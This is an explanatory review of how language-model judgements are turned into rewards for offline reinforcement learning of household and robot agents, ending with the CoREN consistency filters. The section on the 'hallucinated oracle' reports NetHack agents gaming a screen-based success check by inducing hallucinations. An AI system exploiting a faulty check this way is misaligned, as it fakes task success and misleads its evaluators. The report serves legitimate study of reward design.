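# Learning reward functions from language-model labels for offline training of embodied agents

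## Offline training and the missing reward signal

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated character that acts in a physical or simulated space. Engineers commonly train such agents with reinforcement learning (RL), which uses a number called the reward to rate each step and adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Offline RL trains the agent on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction. It needs rewards in the recordings, but recordings of robots usually have none, or only a success-or-failure label at the end. Researchers increasingly use a language model, often one that also reads images or video (a vision-language model, or VLM), to judge the recorded behaviour, and turn its judgements into the missing rewards.

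### The cereal task

In *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on chores in VirtualHome, a simulated home in which they defined 58 possible actions. One chore, putting the cereal in the fridge, takes six actions: find the wall shelf, grab the cereal, find the fridge, open it, put the cereal in, and close it. A trajectory is the record of everything the agent observed and did in one attempt. Each trajectory as a whole has a success flag, which is 1 if the cereal ended up in a closed fridge and 0 otherwise.

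The rule by which the agent picks its next action is its policy, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, in which a factor γ, a little below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Suppose closing the fridge with the cereal inside earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An attempt with no mistakes has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, from the first step.

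*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the standard definitions of value, which is a forecast of return. V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose an agent stands at the closed fridge with the cereal in hand, and its policy makes no mistakes. Opening the fridge has a Q of 0.81, since the reward is two steps further off. Going to look for the bathtub has a Q of about 0.66, since the agent must then come back and still do the rest of the task.

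### Learning from recordings

Live training requires an unfinished policy to act in the world, which is slow and expensive with a real robot and sometimes dangerous. Recorded data also accumulates across tasks. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and so may already have the data it needs to make one with onions and carrots. They cite a grasping system that learned from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further live practice improved it considerably.

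Rewards are harder to obtain. In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute a reward by checking where the cereal is. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that helps people dress. Cloth has no known compact description from which code could compute a reward, so somebody would have to label the recordings by hand.

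Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it does not use rewards. It raises log π(a | s) for every recorded situation s and action a, so the policy learns to imitate good and bad actions alike. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) nonetheless recommends it as a baseline for every offline RL problem, and it is often hard to beat. Its known weakness is drift, in which one mistake takes the agent into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues give an upper bound on expected mistakes that grows with the square of the number of steps, even if every recorded action is optimal. The bound would grow only linearly if the learner could gather new situations with its own policy and obtain the optimal actions for them.

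Offline RL aims to outperform the behavior in the recorded data. In one trajectory, the agent may fetch the cereal and then wander off, while in another it starts with the cereal in hand and finishes the task. With rewards, an algorithm can combine the good parts of both, which researchers call stitching. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline RL can significantly outperform behavioral cloning when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy. On long tasks, offline RL trained on sufficiently noisy data can even outperform behavioral cloning trained on expert data.

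### Why unseen actions look too good

To improve on the recordings, an algorithm has to estimate what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Ordinary Q-learning does so by training Q(s, a) towards a target that contains the best value available in the next situation s′:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the maximum running over all actions a′

At the closed fridge, the recordings may show four of the 58 actions. The network still estimates values for the other 54 by extrapolating from other situations, and some of these estimates are too high and others too low. The training target uses the highest estimate, so it tends to pick up the overestimates. The inflated target then raises the value of the preceding action, which raises the value of the one before it. In live training, the agent would try the overrated action and earn nothing, and its value would fall, but offline training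 has no such correction. As Levine and colleagues describe, the agent's real return climbs at first and then collapses as training continues, and a larger dataset generally does not prevent this.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pushes the suspect values down. In its most common form it minimises, on average over the recorded steps,

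α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · [Q(s, a) − target]²

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first is large when some action has a much higher value than the recorded one. Say the recorded action has a Q of 2 and two unseen actions have 1 and 5. The bracket comes to about 3.1, and some 94% of the downward push falls on the action valued at 5. Once that value has dropped to 1, the bracket is down to about 0.6. With α large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, though single actions that are common in the recordings may remain overrated. The guarantee is relative to the rewards in the data. If those are wrong, CQL is cautious about the wrong quantity.

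Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), instead avoids evaluating unseen actions by fitting V and Q only on recorded steps.

V: minimise |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q: minimise [r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s, a)]²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, the first line would make V the average of the recorded actions' values. With τ at 0.9, actions better than V count nine times as much as actions worse than V, so V moves up towards the value of the best recorded action. If one recorded action in ten has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.1, but V settles at 0.5 when τ is 0.9 and at about 0.92 when τ is 0.99. V can therefore replace the maximum in Q-learning without evaluating any unseen actions.

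The policy comes last, by weighted imitation:

π: maximise exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better the action was than expected in that situation. At β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated walking and running, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.22, so the agent imitates the better action twenty times as strongly. At β = 0 all weights are 1 and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. IQL is still in use. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) applies it to robot data from imperfect controllers, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes the same value-learning step.

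How much rewards improve an agent trained offline depends on the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues tested three methods on six datasets in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, most of which contain few or no near-optimal trajectories. The normalised scores summed to 378 for IQL, 304 for CQL and 100 for behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards. On three datasets of kitchen manipulation, the totals were 160, 145 and 155, in the same order. Experiments on data like the kitchen datasets are therefore a poor test of reward quality, and offline RL sometimes trains a competent agent even from rewards that are plainly wrong.

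### One flag for many steps

A reward is sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, and dense if it distinguishes good steps from bad ones throughout an attempt. The success flag is about as sparse as a reward can be. An attempt that gets five actions right but leaves the fridge open earns 0, the same as an attempt spent entirely in the bathroom, and the flag doesn't identify the faulty step. Credit for a success has to propagate backwards through Q, from closing the fridge to putting the cereal in to opening the door, and each estimate depends on the one after it.

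Sparse rewards can be enough for offline training. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze with a reward only at the goal and recorded one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. From this data, IQL recovered values close to the true optimum. Sparse rewards worked much less well for household chores. An agent that Lee and colleagues trained with CQL on sparse rewards alone completed 5.6% of their detailed test instructions and 8.0% of the vaguer ones. The advantage that Kumar, Hong and colleagues found under sparse rewards was over cloning, and an agent can outperform cloning and still fail at the chore. To address the problem, Lee and colleagues built CoREN, which has a language model score every action and filters the scores for consistency.

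Dense rewards help only if they are roughly right. If the agent gets a point each time it picks up the cereal box, then with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it earns a higher discounted return by putting the box down and picking it up again forever than by finishing the task. These points are false positives, meaning high rewards for behaviour that did not accomplish the task.

### The forms a label can take

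The labeller is the model whose answers become rewards, and the question put to it can take several forms.

| Form of label | What the labeller judges | Example from the cereal task | How it becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action score | One action in one situation | At the shelf, "grab cereal" gets 2 and "grab creamy buns" gets 0 | Directly, at that step |
| Preference label | Two images or stretches of behaviour | Cereal in hand is closer to the goal than cereal on the shelf | Through a reward model fitted to many such answers |
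| Progress score | One moment in an attempt | Cereal in hand, fridge not yet found: about a third done | As it stands, or as the change since the last step |
| Whole-episode score | A complete attempt | Cereal in the fridge, door left open: 4 out of 5 | At the end of the trajectory |

The action scores in the table follow the scale of Lee and colleagues, which runs from −2 to 2. A whole-episode score is finer than a success flag because a near miss can score higher than a wasted attempt, but neither shows which step deserves the credit.

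Preference labels are used to train a reward model, a network that can then assign rewards to data the labeller never saw. This extra step has a practical motive, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. The finding about consistency may not hold for language models, which may not rate the way people do.

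### From preferences to rewards

Almost all of this work turns preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the summed rewards of two stretches of behaviour. The model gives the probability that the labeller prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

If A has a reward of 1 and B has 0, the probability that A is preferred is e / (e + 1), or 73%. A gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 11 and 10 also give 73%, and the zero point of the learned scale is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

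Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the labeller's answers. The reward model starts with arbitrary rewards, and training adjusts them to make those answers as probable as possible by minimising −log P for the option the labeller preferred. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if it chose B, so an unexpected answer changes the network more. If the labeller picks A nine times in ten, the difference between the two rewards converges to log 9, about 2.2.

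The Bradley–Terry model allows for some wrong answers, most often when two options are nearly equal. Christiano and colleagues added a constant 10% chance of a random answer, because people also make mistakes on easy cases. Neither allowance covers errors that always point the same way. If a VLM regularly mistakes an open fridge for a closed one, Bradley–Terry can't distinguish the mistake from a preference, and the reward model learns it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that the reward model is fitted to compare trajectories but then used to train an agent, and a good fit on comparisons may still produce a poor policy.

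### Labelling once, or throughout

A buffer of 1,000 stretches of behaviour contains 499,500 pairs, so every system has to choose which pairs to label, and when. In live training, labelling can continue as the policy learns. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has a simulated robot arm attempt a task, collects a VLM's preferences, updates the reward model, updates the policy on the new rewards, and then repeats the cycle. Offline training has a single round of labelling. Venkataraman and colleagues sample pairs of images from the recordings, ask a VLM which image is closer to the goal, fit a reward model, use it to label every recorded step, and then run IQL.

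When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of live training, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score them, and kept repeating the same rally endlessly. Its behaviour had moved beyond what the labels covered. This problem is less likely during offline RL training, because the recordings stay fixed and the reward model scores only the kind of behaviour it was fitted on. But nobody sees the policy act until training is over, so its behaviour can't reveal mistakes in the labels before then.

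### What counts as ground truth

Researchers need a ground truth to test the labels against. In a simulator, this can be the built-in reward, which code computes from quantities such as positions, distances and velocities. Researchers hide this reward from the agent and can use it to check every label. In other cases, the ground truth is the measured outcome of the task. Venkataraman and colleagues, for example, counted how often the trained agent opened a drawer or got a ball into a goal. Such outcomes test the labels only indirectly, because the agent may succeed even when the labels are wrong. When nobody has managed to write a formula for a behaviour, such as the backflips that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot, a person has to watch and score it.

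A simulator's reward and human judgments can differ. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on comparisons that exactly followed the simulator's reward, and separately on comparisons by people they had told to prefer a robot standing upright. The robot trained on the human comparisons scored significantly higher on the simulator's reward.

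## The first rewards made from language-model answers

In 2023, three research groups turned a language model's answers into rewards. One group's labels were verdicts on whole episodes, another's were scores for single actions, and the third's were preferences between two moments. Their agents negotiated, moved a simulated robot arm or explored a dungeon, and all of them learned while interacting with their environments. Later offline systems used all three kinds of label and had some of the same weaknesses.

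### Judging a whole episode

Some aims are easier to recognise than to define, such as negotiating in a "versatile" style. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a text-only model, to label the behaviour of agents being trained towards such aims. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's aim, a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether the behaviour met the aim. A short program searched the reply and gave a reward of 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No".

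The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The agent played the second role for imaginary users who would, for instance, reject any share below 30%. The prompt contained examples of good and bad decisions but not the threshold itself. In four two-player matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the language model had to identify, without examples, which outcomes satisfied a well-known concept, such as equal rewards for both players. In the negotiation game DealOrNoDeal, two players divide books, hats and balls over as many as 100 steps, and the agent had to negotiate in a particular style.

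Kwon and colleagues wrote a true reward function for each aim and used it only for evaluation, so they could measure how many labels were right. They compared GPT-3 with a small classifier trained on the same examples or, when there were no examples, with GPT-3 given a prompt that left out the aim.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Correct labels, GPT-3 | Correct labels, comparison | Accuracy of the agent trained on GPT-3's labels | Accuracy of an agent trained on the true reward |
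|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 10, or 1 with an explanation | 91% | 67% (classifier) | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | None | 61% | 19% (aim left out) | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 3, each with an explanation | 90% | 50% (classifier) | 80% | 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game, the classifier did about as well as GPT-3 with ten examples but worse with one. GPT-3 could also use the explanation attached to the example, and without that explanation its labelling accuracy dropped by about 32% on average. In DealOrNoDeal, the classifier would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. The wording of the prompt had a moderate effect. For the "stubborn" style, GPT-3 labelled 97% of negotiations correctly with the original prompt, 91% when synonyms replaced the word "stubborn", and 79% when the explanations changed.

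Label accuracy only roughly predicts how well the agent will do. In the matrix games, several outcomes could satisfy the same concept and the agent needed to find only one, so it could do well even if GPT-3 had missed the others. For the "versatile" style, the classifier's accuracy was close to GPT-3's because it output "no" 96% of the time and most of the negotiations really weren't versatile. But a reward that is almost always 0 gives an agent very little to learn from, and the agent trained on the classifier's labels did much worse.

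One answer per episode gives a reward as sparse as a success flag. This was enough in DealOrNoDeal partly because the agent had already learned to negotiate from human dialogues, and the reward only had to change its style. An agent that hasn't yet learned to put cereal in a fridge needs more guidance.

### Judging single moves

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge a simulated robot arm's movements during training. Their system, Lafite-RL, taught the arm to push buttons and take an umbrella out of a stand. The simulator itself gave a reward only for completing the task.

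The labeller was Vicuna-13B, a fairly small open model that reads text but not images, so a program described each movement in words, using the coordinates of the gripper and the objects. Vicuna first listed the distances it needed, and a function computed them. In response to a second prompt, Vicuna named the phase the task had reached, such as approaching or lifting, and labelled the movement a "good move" or a "bad move". The phase matters because lowering the gripper is correct while approaching the umbrella but usually wrong once the gripper is holding it.

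A good move earned a reward of 1 and a bad move −1. If the program found neither phrase in the reply, the reward was 0, so a zero meant an unusable answer rather than a neutral judgement.

The labels improved results considerably. A robot trained with them pushed the buttons in 70.3% of test episodes, compared with 41.6% for a robot that had only the simulator's reward. On the umbrella task, the success rates were 68.7% and 26.1%. These are averages over just three training runs on two tasks, and Chu and colleagues did not measure how many of the labels were correct.

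Lafite-RL could also tolerate a good many wrong labels, because it added them to the simulator's reward:

reward = simulator's reward + labeller's score

Completing the task earned 100 points. An episode lasted at most 100 steps and Vicuna labeled every fourth step, so the labels could add or subtract at most 25 points in total. Even if every label was wrong, an episode that completed the task still earned more than one that failed. Later offline systems often had no such reward for completing the task, or had only a success flag.

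The method needs object coordinates, which are available in a simulator but not in a camera recording. It also calls the labeller throughout training. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that this is impractical for agents that learn from billions of observations. It is less of a problem offline, where the dataset is fixed and the labeller has to judge each step only once. Lee and colleagues later adapted both Lafite-RL and the method of Kwon and colleagues to offline training, as baselines for CoREN.

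### Comparing captions from recorded play

The closest forerunner of today's offline systems is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which trained an agent to play the video game NetHack. In NetHack, a hero explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. A game can take tens of thousands of steps, and the hero dies easily.

Motif is relevant to embodied agents, even though NetHack involves no robot or physics, because it learned its reward entirely from recordings that contained neither rewards nor actions. Venkataraman and colleagues later followed the same steps with images of robots, collecting comparisons, training a reward model on them and then training an agent. Only the last step differed, since Motif's agent learned by playing the game and theirs learned offline.

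The recordings came from agents at different stages of training. On 10–20% of screens, NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions for the recorded moments. They drew 500,000 pairs of moments and gave each pair's captions to Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted the model to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both captions, and then choose the first, the second or neither.

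The option to choose neither reduced the number of forced guesses. In fitting the reward model, Klissarov and colleagues treated such an answer as half a vote for each side:

loss = −½ · log P(A over B) − ½ · log P(B over A)

When the answer is "neither", the loss is lowest, at 0.69, if the two messages have equal rewards, and rises to 1.55 if the rewards differ by 3. Training on this answer therefore moves the two rewards closer together.

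Two further adjustments limited the damage from bad labels. Messages that scored below the median earned nothing, which discarded much of the noise along with some real information. The remaining rewards shrank each time a message recurred:

reward = r(message) / N³

Here N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. Opening a second door earns 1/8 of the reward for opening the first, and opening a third door earns 1/27.

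An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Training on the sum of the two rewards raised the score further. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded.

Motif's agent outscored the agent trained on the score itself, probably because the score was a poor guide to learning. Going deeper earns points immediately, so the agent trained on the score hurried down to levels where the monsters were too strong for it. Motif's agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Llama 2 also favoured messages about doors and hidden passages, which don't matter much in themselves but often lead somewhere useful. Such a reward resembles the value V(s) because it already includes a forecast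 of later success, so the agent can more easily connect that success to the door.

Motif's performance fell only slightly when it used about 100,000 pairs instead of 500,000, but collapsed with a few tens of thousands. The labels were flawed because Llama 2 tended to choose longer messages regardless of their content.

Zheng and colleagues identified a more basic problem. The method was meant to supply a missing reward, but it depended on another one, because Klissarov and colleagues had first trained agents on the game score for a billion steps to obtain varied recordings. Zheng and colleagues instead labelled the agent's own experience as it played. Their best version matched Motif on every task but one, although the labeller typically received no more than 0.04% of the observations. In offline training, the recordings already exist, and the main question is whether they are varied enough.

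### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but Klissarov and colleagues found that these agents almost never left the first level.

The agents had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating hero sees other creatures in changing shapes. The agents then stayed close to another monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it counted the task as complete.

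The false positive came from the task's own success check, not from a labelling error by Llama 2. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, because they didn't survive long enough or fight well enough. Adding Motif's reward taught agents these skills, and the faulty check rewarded them for using the skills in this way. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour separately but the combination did not.

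When the prompt was reworded to mean nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. With the original prompt, the agent also learned to find the Oracle, though less often, after Klissarov and colleagues changed the success check so that a hallucinating hero could not pass it.

This failure depended on live training, in which an agent can try many strategies and repeat whatever is rewarded. An offline agent would be unlikely to learn the trick unless some of the recordings already contained it. The case also shows that a ground-truth measure can mislead, because the result would have looked like a breakthrough if Klissarov and colleagues had reported only the success rate.

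### Rewards written as code

Other researchers in 2023 asked language models to write a program that computes the reward. The model then doesn't have to judge any behaviour, and each run of the program takes very little compute, so it can run billions of times.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulator and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs. *Eureka* trained an agent with each one that ran, then picked the best program using a measure of true task performance. GPT-4 received that program along with a summary of how training had gone, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and five separate searches produced 400 candidates per task. The final rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

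*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in a similar way but relied on people to find the faults. The generated programs worked about as well as expert-written rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. When the instruction was ambiguous, a person watched a video of the trained agent and described the problem. One four-legged robot had learned to lie down upside down, and one sentence of feedback corrected this.

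These results are stronger than anything the three labelling systems achieved on robots, but they depend on conditions that are rare in offline training. A reward program needs variables, such as the distance between the cereal and the fridge, but a camera recording contains only pixels. Both methods also require training agents and measuring their performance before each improvement to the program. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that methods like Eureka need many full training runs for this reason.

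Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that needs neither the simulator's source code nor a ready-made performance measure. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses reward programs that take in the motion of objects in video, and it fits them to a few demonstrations without new interaction, which brings it closer to offline use. Labels still apply more broadly. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of using language models across different domains and found that rewards based on the models' feedback were the most generally applicable.

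### When the agent cannot act

Live training can quickly expose a reward that sounds sensible but doesn't fit the environment. For example, Llama 2 favoured messages about weapons and armour, which are useful in NetHack, but in the version Klissarov and colleagues used, the agent had no action for picking them up or putting them on. When they removed the penalty for repeated messages, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing items it couldn't use.

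Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in a household. An agent has to water the plants, and the labeller must score "go to living room" and "go to balcony". Both are reasonable, and the right answer depends on where the home keeps its flowerpot. If the pot is in the living room but the labeller prefers the balcony, a live agent would go to the balcony, find nothing to water and fail. If the agent also received a reward for completing the task, its estimate of the balcony's value would fall. Without that reward, someone watching could still see the mistake and change the prompt.

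In offline training, the wrong score stays in the dataset, and the agent learns from it again on every pass. CQL and IQL do little to prevent this because they guard against overvaluing actions that are missing from the recordings, and the trip to the balcony is in the recordings. Any check on the label has to use what is already available: the success flags, known facts about the home, and the labeller's answers to other questions about the same scene.

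## CoREN: filtering action scores for consistency

Lee and colleagues published CoREN, short for consistency-guided reward ensemble, in November 2024. It labels recordings in two stages. In the first stage, a language model scores each recorded action under five different prompts, and three consistency checks reduce the five scores to three. In the second stage, a small network combines the three scores into one reward using the success flags.

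An offline agent can't search for the flowerpot, so the checks test whether the model's answers agree with one another and with a short answer key about household scenes. How well this agreement can compensate for missing information depends on why the model's answers are wrong.

### Scoring one action

The labeller, Gemini 1.0 Pro in the main experiments, receives only text. Each question contains the instruction, the list of available actions, the actions completed so far, the names of the visible objects, whatever the agent is holding, and one action to score. In the cereal task, for instance, the labeller may read that the agent has found the wall shelf, that cereal, creamy buns, crackers, a mug and a few other things are in view, and that the agent's hands are empty. It must then say how many points "grab cereal" deserves, on this scale:

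| Score | Meaning | Example at the wall shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The action that should come next | Grab cereal |
| 1 | An action that indirectly performs or supports that step | None |
| 0 | An action on a visible object that doesn't affect the task | Grab creamy buns |
| −1 | A search for an object unrelated to the task | Find bathtub |
| −2 | An action that is impossible at the moment | Grab salmon, which is not in sight |

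Labelling is harder when the instruction is less detailed. If the instruction lists all six steps of the cereal task, the labeller mostly has to identify the current step in the list. If it only asks the agent to stow the leftovers after breakfast, the labeller also has to work out the steps.

One of the five prompts contains only the scale and the required format. Three add examples of scored actions, with different examples in each. The fifth adds reasoning written by a person, who sorts the available actions into groups before scoring them. The groups are actions related to the task, harmless actions on visible objects, irrelevant searches, actions that interfere with the task, and impossible actions. The model's answers are sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.7, so even the same prompt can return different scores.

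The prompts differ in their instructions as well as their examples. One words the scale differently and gives −1 to actions that can't be carried out, where the standard scale gives −2. The model can therefore follow two prompts correctly and still score "grab salmon" differently. The written reasoning is also inconsistent, because it lists "find fridge" among the actions related to the cereal task and then gives it −1 along with the irrelevant searches. Some of the disagreement between prompts thus comes from the prompts themselves rather than from what the model knows about homes.

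### A vote across prompts

The contextual check is a plain vote. If Rₙ is the score that the labeller gives to an action under prompt n, the contextual score is

r_C = the value of r that maximises Σₙ 1(Rₙ = r), with n running from 1 to 5

The sum counts the prompts that produced the score r. Lee and colleagues use the vote to cancel biases from the wording or examples of a particular prompt.

The vote is a variant of self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that voting over 40 sampled answers significantly improved arithmetic in all four language models tested. Self-consistency relies on chance variation between answers to the same prompt, whereas CoREN also changes the prompt.

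Voting suits arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong, better than it suits a rating scale, because it doesn't account for the distance between scores. A score of 1 is much closer to 2 than to −2, yet scores of 2, 1, 0, −2 and −2 produce a result of −2, although only two of the five prompts produced negative scores. Votes can also tie. An odd number of voters prevents ties between two options, but with five options the votes can split 2–2–1, and the equation doesn't define a winner in that case.

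### Naming the relevant objects

The structural check removes a prompt's vote if the labeller, working from that prompt, fails to identify which visible objects are relevant to the task. This is easier than scoring an action, so a labeller that gets it wrong has probably also misread the scene when scoring the action.

Rₙ counts towards r_S only if answerₙ(o) matches key(o)

Here o is the agent's observation, meaning the objects in view. GPT-4 wrote the answer key of 139 question-answer pairs. For each recorded observation, a program finds the most similar observation in the key and adds its question to the prompt. It measures similarity with a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares the labeller's answer with GPT-4's in the same way and discards the prompt's score if the similarity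 is below 0.5. A vote among the remaining prompts determines the structural score r_S.

With 139 pairs for about 8,000 trajectories, the labeller will often answer a question about a similar scene rather than the recorded one. The answer key can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues print two of its entries, and one lists "desk, cat" as the correct answer although the visible objects are paper, a computer screen, a desk, a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. GPT-4 probably took the cat from the instruction, since one of the household tasks is to put the cat on the desk.

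A labeller that correctly answers "desk" may still pass, because the threshold allows partial matches, but it would score lower than one that repeated GPT-4's mistake. The worked example in the reasoning prompt has a similar fault, since it names the fridge as a relevant object at the wall shelf, where no fridge is visible. Two printed entries are too few to estimate how many of the 139 are wrong.

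Even a perfect key would test only part of what scoring an action requires, because the labeller can correctly identify both the cereal and the fridge as relevant and still be wrong about which comes first.

### Checking a plan backwards

The temporal check deals with order, in the sense of the order of steps in a plan, not of frames in a video. For each prompt, CoREN goes through a trajectory and collects the action that the labeller rated highest in each situation:

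Hₙ = the set of actions a with the highest Rₙ(o, a), for every observation o in the trajectory

Taken literally, this requires scores for all 58 actions in every situation, including those the agent never tried. CoREN then presents the collected actions to the labeller as a sequence and asks whether carrying it out would fulfil the instruction. The labeller must answer "possible" or "impossible".

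Rₙ counts towards r_T unless the action is in Hₙ and the answer is "impossible"

The method then takes a vote over the remaining prompts, as before. A second prompt states that the sequence is wrong and has the labeller identify which steps are out of order, but the equations use only the yes-or-no answer.

Lee and colleagues call this backward verification, a term used earlier in work on mathematical reasoning. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) describes a method in which a model solves a problem, then checks each candidate answer by working backwards. Suppose Ann has 3 apples, buys 4 more, and the candidate answer is 7. The method hides the 3, and the model has to work out how many apples Ann had at first, given that she ends up with 7. If it gets 3, the candidate gains support. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in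 Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, combined this kind of check with ordinary voting and got more accurate results than with voting alone.

The arithmetic version is a real test because the hidden number is known, so a program can check whether the model got it right. There is no known answer to check the model's verdict against in CoREN's version, since nobody knows in advance whether the sequence would work. CoREN's version resembles the true-or-false check that the 2022 method uses for general questions, where the model judges whether all the statements fit together.

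The check was built to catch scores that are too high, and it does nothing about scores that are too low. Suppose that under one prompt the labeller gets five steps of the cereal task right but scores "grab creamy buns" above "grab cereal" at the shelf. The collected sequence never picks up the cereal, so the labeller should answer "impossible". CoREN then drops this prompt's top scores for the whole trajectory, including the five correct ones. If the recorded agent did grab the cereal, the low score for that action stays in the vote because it was not one of the prompt's top scores, though the other four prompts may still outvote it.

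Failed trajectories cause another difficulty. Lee and colleagues made them by inserting random actions into successful ones. Suppose the task is to put cereal in the fridge, and the agent reaches the shelf but then goes to the bathtub. The best action is to find the shelf at the start, grab the cereal at the shelf, and find the shelf again at the bathtub. Each judgement is right, but the three actions in sequence don't get the cereal into the fridge.

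### The apple sandwich

In one example from Lee and colleagues, the instruction is to enjoy an apple sandwich. The agent has found the coffee table, grabbed the apple, found the toaster and grabbed a slice of bread. The labeller must now score the action "put apple on bread slice". In the expert trajectory, the agent first goes to the kitchen table and puts the bread down, so a score of 2 would be premature.

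| Prompt | Score | Contextual vote | Structural vote | Temporal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Counts | Dropped | Counts |
| 2 | −2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 3 | 2 | Counts | Counts | Dropped |
| 4 | −2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 5 | 1 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Result of the votes | | Tie between 2 and −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Result as printed | | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The contextual vote is tied, with two votes each for 2 and −2. Under prompt 1 the labeller misidentified the relevant objects, so the structural check removes its score of 2, and −2 wins by two votes to one. The filter works as intended here, but the margin is narrow. The score of 1 from prompt 5 also supports the action, so counting only approval and disapproval would produce another tie.

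The temporal check removes prompt 3's score of 2, which should also give −2, but the printed total is 2. The marks for the individual prompts are probably right and the printed total wrong, because the check is designed to remove high scores and the score it removed was high.

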